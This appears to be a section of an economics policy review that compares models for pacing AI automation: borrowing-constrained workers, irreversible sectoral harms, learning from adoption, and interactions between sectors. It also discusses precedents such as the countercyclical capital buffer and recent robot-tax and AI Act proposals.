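### Workers who cannot borrow

The tax in these models redistributes income from people who gain to people who lose. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that a government should slow automation even if it does not want to redistribute income.

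Displaced workers in their model earn less for a while, then recover part of the loss as they move into new jobs. They would like to borrow against their future income, but lenders won't let them. Suppose slower automation would give a displaced worker $100 more this year and $110 less next year. At an interest rate of 5%, that is a bad deal for anyone who can borrow. But a worker with no savings and rent to pay might give up $130 next year for $100 now. Firms use the market interest rate to choose how much to automate, so they ignore how much more these workers value money now, and they automate too much.

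In a version fitted to US data, the best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax lengthens the time taken to complete half the transition to automation from 16 years to 22. Welfare rises by 0.80% for workers in automated occupations, but falls by 0.19% for other current workers and 0.08% for new generations. The overall gain is 0.20%. In a 2022 working-paper version, Beraja and Zorzi put the gain at 4%, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction.

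The model has two occupations, and only one can be automated. If the other were automated too, displaced workers would have no better occupation to move to. That would make them poorer, but it wouldn't necessarily strengthen this argument. Workers want to borrow because they expect their income to recover, and they would have less reason to borrow if they didn't expect a recovery. When Beraja and Zorzi made it harder to change occupation, slower automation helped displaced workers more, but the total gain hardly changed.

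### Harm that is hard to undo

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast sectors should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using it by then can't switch back, and the damage in each is worth one to five times its output.

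Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The probability that a disaster is still to come after t years is

$$\mu(t) = \frac{0.2\,e^{-0.05t}}{0.2\,e^{-0.05t} + 0.8},$$

which falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should adopt when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck.

If the new technology improves at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the safest sectors should adopt after about 18 years and the riskiest after a little over 40. If the new technology improves at 3.8%, the safest should adopt after about nine years, but the riskiest should wait almost 60. Faster progress delays adoption in the riskiest sectors because a more powerful technology does more damage.

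These dates are sensitive to the discount rate. With growth of 3.8% and a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage counts as 500 times the damage in the first year. Raising the discount rate to 5% shortens the wait for full adoption from almost 60 years to about 32.

The sectors in the model don't buy from one another or compete for workers, and national output is the sum of their outputs. Acemoglu and Lensman note that the results would be identical if each sector faced a separate disaster. The model therefore supports caution about each risky sector, and would do so even if there were only one.

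Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that using AI may be the only way to discover its harms. Suppose AI would produce $10 billion of benefits a year, with a 30% chance of also causing $30 billion of harm a year. Wider use in the first year makes people more likely to discover any harm, and full use makes them certain to discover it. Next year's benefits and harms count 90% as much as this year's.

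| First-year adoption | Expected gain if reversible, $ billion | Expected gain if irreversible, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 59% | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Full | 7.3 | 1.9 |

Firms should adopt AI for all uses at once if they can stop using it when it proves harmful. Otherwise, the best choice is to start with about 59% of uses.

Early deployments are harder to learn from when the harm comes from an interaction between sectors. If law automates first, the results may be excellent because displaced workers can still fill vacancies in banking. The harm appears only when banking automates too. A government could test for it by letting both sectors automate in one region, only law in another and only banking in a third. The comparison would work if few workers and customers crossed between regions.

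### Arguments that need only one sector

None of these theories requires a harmful interaction.

| Theory | Reason to slow automation | Would it hold if only one sector automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Pay falls before workers can move | Yes |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Routine workers can't change occupation | Yes |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots increase inequality | Yes |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | Yes |
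| Acemoglu and Lensman | Sectors may be unable to reverse a harmful change | Yes |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Firms ignore the sales their rivals lose | Yes, if it has several firms |

Someone who accepts one of these arguments can support slower automation without evidence of a harmful interaction. Such evidence would not be enough to justify pacing. It would mainly be useful for adjusting the size, length or target of a policy that already had another reason behind it.

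Links between sectors can still change the size of a tax greatly when their effects only add up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would set the tax equal to the lost sales that an automating firm doesn't bear itself. In their example of seven firms, the tax is 30% of the wage for each automated task, which doubles the cost of the AI. Workers in the example spend half their income in their own sector. If they spent the other half in other sectors, and the tax also covered those sectors' losses, it would rise to 65% of the wage and firms would automate nothing. The example is extreme because owners spend none of their profits, but it shows that data on what households buy could matter more for the tax than any interaction effect.

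### Whether firms would wait anyway

Firms sometimes adopt new technology slowly for their own reasons. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a US Senate committee that American manufacturers began switching to electricity in the 1890s but didn't use more electricity than steam power until about 1920. Most of the gains came after they had redesigned their factories. Tractors took two decades to spread from the Wheat Belt to the Corn Belt.

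If AI also requires firms to reorganise, it may spread slowly enough for workers to adjust. But each firm's delay depends on its own costs, so delays won't necessarily be longest where the harm to others is greatest. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms may even adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the platforms would adopt AI early even though they should adopt it late.

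Firms can't easily agree to wait for one another, since each would gain by breaking the agreement and competition authorities might treat it as a cartel.

### What waiting costs

Delay is most expensive where sectors complement each other. In the earlier example, automating law adds $10 billion to annual output and automating both law and banking adds $36 billion, so once law is automated, each year of delay in automating banking costs $26 billion.

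Suppose that without the delay, 100,000 people would each spend a year out of work and lose $60,000 in wages. The delay then saves $6 billion in wages. If the government instead let banks go ahead and replaced all the lost wages, the economy would still be $20 billion better off. Waiting would be worthwhile only if preventing one person's year of unemployment were worth more than $260,000. It might be if people never regained their old earnings. US workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports lost an average of about half a year's pay between 1992 and 2007, relative to other workers, but that average includes many who kept their jobs.

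A country that waits alone may also protect fewer jobs than it expects. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, imports displace workers the same way machines do. If British law firms had to postpone automation while foreign firms did not, clients could send their contracts abroad, and British paralegals would lose their jobs anyway. Hospitals and courts face less of this competition, so one country could more easily pace automation there.

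### Acting on the harm directly

If a government could identify and pay everyone displaced by automation, Lehr and Restrepo's reason for taxing machines would disappear, but identifying them is difficult. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, which helped workers who lost jobs to imports, paid out less than one extra cent for each dollar of income lost.

A general safety net avoids that problem but also helps people whom automation hasn't affected. When Lehr and Restrepo let the government choose both policies, it raised income tax rates by only about one percentage point and kept the automation tax almost unchanged, because the disruption affected a small share of workers and so most of the help went to others. If AI disrupted many sectors at once, a broad programme would reach more of the people who needed it, which could strengthen the case for insurance relative to a tax.

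Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a wage supplement would need to be worth about $20,000 in today's money to the average displaced worker to help as much as their automation tax. That comes to $2 billion for 100,000 workers, well below the cost of the delay in the banking example. For tens of millions of workers, the total would far exceed what the United States has spent on trade adjustment.

Whether governments would have the money depends partly on how they tax capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 EU countries, most of which tax wages more heavily than income from capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, but the budget deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of output because more income goes to lightly taxed capital and people want public services to grow too. If governments kept services at their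 present level, the deficit would fall by 1.5 points. The model compares economies before and after automation but doesn't cover the years between, so it can't be used to test pacing. Slower adoption would presumably postpone the shortfall without removing it.

Fornaro and Wolf show that interest rate cuts and employment subsidies address a fall in demand without limiting automation. Neither helps during an AI outage, which requires a backup instead.

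### A precedent from banking

Regulators already have one policy that tightens as a shared risk builds up. The countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III banking rules of 2010, requires banks to hold extra capital after lending has grown unusually fast and lets them use it when losses arrive. The suggested size of the buffer depends on how far credit, as a share of GDP, has risen above its long-run trend. It is zero until the gap reaches 2 percentage points, then rises linearly to 2.5% of banks' risk-weighted assets (a total that counts riskier loans more heavily) at a gap of 10 points.

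The formula is only a guide, and regulators have often departed from it. The Bank of England had raised the buffer to 1% by late 2018, although credit was well below its trend. In December 2019 it announced a rise to 2%, giving banks the usual year's notice. Before the rise took effect, the pandemic struck, and the Bank cut the buffer to zero in March 2020. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero, so it had nothing to release.

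Several countries released their buffers quickly in 2020. It is hard to tell how much the releases supported lending, because governments were also guaranteeing loans and central banks were providing cheap funding. Many regulators have since decided to keep some buffer in ordinary times, so they can release it even if the trigger gives no warning.

A trigger for pacing AI would be harder to build, because regulators have no past crises of this kind to fit it to. Mistakes would also cost more, since an unnecessary year's delay costs $26 billion in the banking example, while an unnecessary capital buffer makes loans only slightly more expensive. If about 70% of warnings were false, as in the earlier calculation, delaying deployment after every warning would be worthwhile only if the delays were very valuable when the warnings were right. Regulators can also release a capital buffer overnight,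 but they couldn't quickly restore jobs lost because a warning came too late.

### Ways to use a model's results

Regulators could use the models in several ways that differ in how much they depend on accurate forecasts.

| Design | What a model would have to supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax that rises with displacement | How many displaced workers can compete for each vacancy | Firms may automate early to avoid a higher rate |
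| Staggered approval of critical uses | The harm from each use, and which uses customers need together | Safe uses may have to wait |
| Larger buffers | The shortfall if several sectors need the buffer at once | Someone has to pay for capacity that usually stands idle |
| Disclosure and stress tests | Losses when sectors automate separately and together | Firms may learn of the harm and carry on |

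A tax could respond to an interaction between sectors without anyone having to identify which sectors cause it. In the example with ten vacancies, there are 0.8 jobseekers per vacancy if only law or only banking automates, and 1.6 if both do. A tax that begins above one jobseeker per vacancy would apply only if both automate. But an ordinary recession would also trigger it, so a regulator would need to distinguish the two causes. A tax on the total number of workers ever displaced would rise too late, since Lehr and Restrepo's tax is highest early in the transition, before most of the displacement.

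Acemoglu and Lensman analyse a form of staggered approval they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low potential for harm can adopt freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. Unlike a uniform tax, a sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt. They prove that some version of it is better than no regulation whenever firms ignore part of the damage they cause. A tax tailored to each sector could do better, but it might amount to a ban. In their example, firms bear half of a loss worth four times their output, and the tax on such a sector would start at about 71% of its output.

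A sandbox that covers one sector at a time could put sectors that ought to automate together on different schedules. If hospitals have to wait but their software suppliers don't, hospitals may get new systems they aren't allowed to use. Production-network models could help by identifying which approvals would be of little use without approvals in other sectors.

Larger buffers require the least forecasting. In the earlier example of a backup AI provider too small to serve law and banking at once, another 60 units of capacity would cover a failure that hits both. A regulator can calculate that number without knowing when the failure will happen, and neither sector has to delay adoption. The same approach works for bank capital. It works less well for vacancies, because an employer can't keep a job open for years in case a displaced paralegal needs it. Wage insurance and paid retraining could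 still give displaced workers more time to find new jobs.

Disclosure and stress tests cost little, and they help most when firms bear the losses themselves. A bank that learns its backup won't work in a joint outage has a strong reason to find another. Disclosure does less to prevent automation that reduces other firms' sales. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, every firm knows the harm automation will do but still automates too much.

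### Proposals so far

Governments have taken a few narrow steps to discourage automation. Beraja and Zorzi list a cut in South Korea's tax credits for automation investment, an excise tax on autonomous vehicles in Nevada and a proposal in Geneva to tax automated cashiers. All three apply to particular investments or machines, regardless of what is happening in other sectors.

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a staff report that called for a "robot tax" on large companies. The staff used ChatGPT to estimate, one occupation at a time, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Adding up separate estimates for each occupation leaves out competition for vacancies and any jobs created by lower prices. A month later, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. These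 reports could supply some of the data that a sectoral model needs, though the bill would not limit adoption.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to staggered approval, since it sets stricter rules for uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure. Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as support for this approach. But the Act classifies each use by its own risks, so a use that is safe alone but harmful in combination with another would not face stricter rules for that reason. In June 2026 testimony, Rinehart recommended that Congress improve scenario planning and economic data. Governments would need both before they could base the pace of adoption on a model of many sectors.
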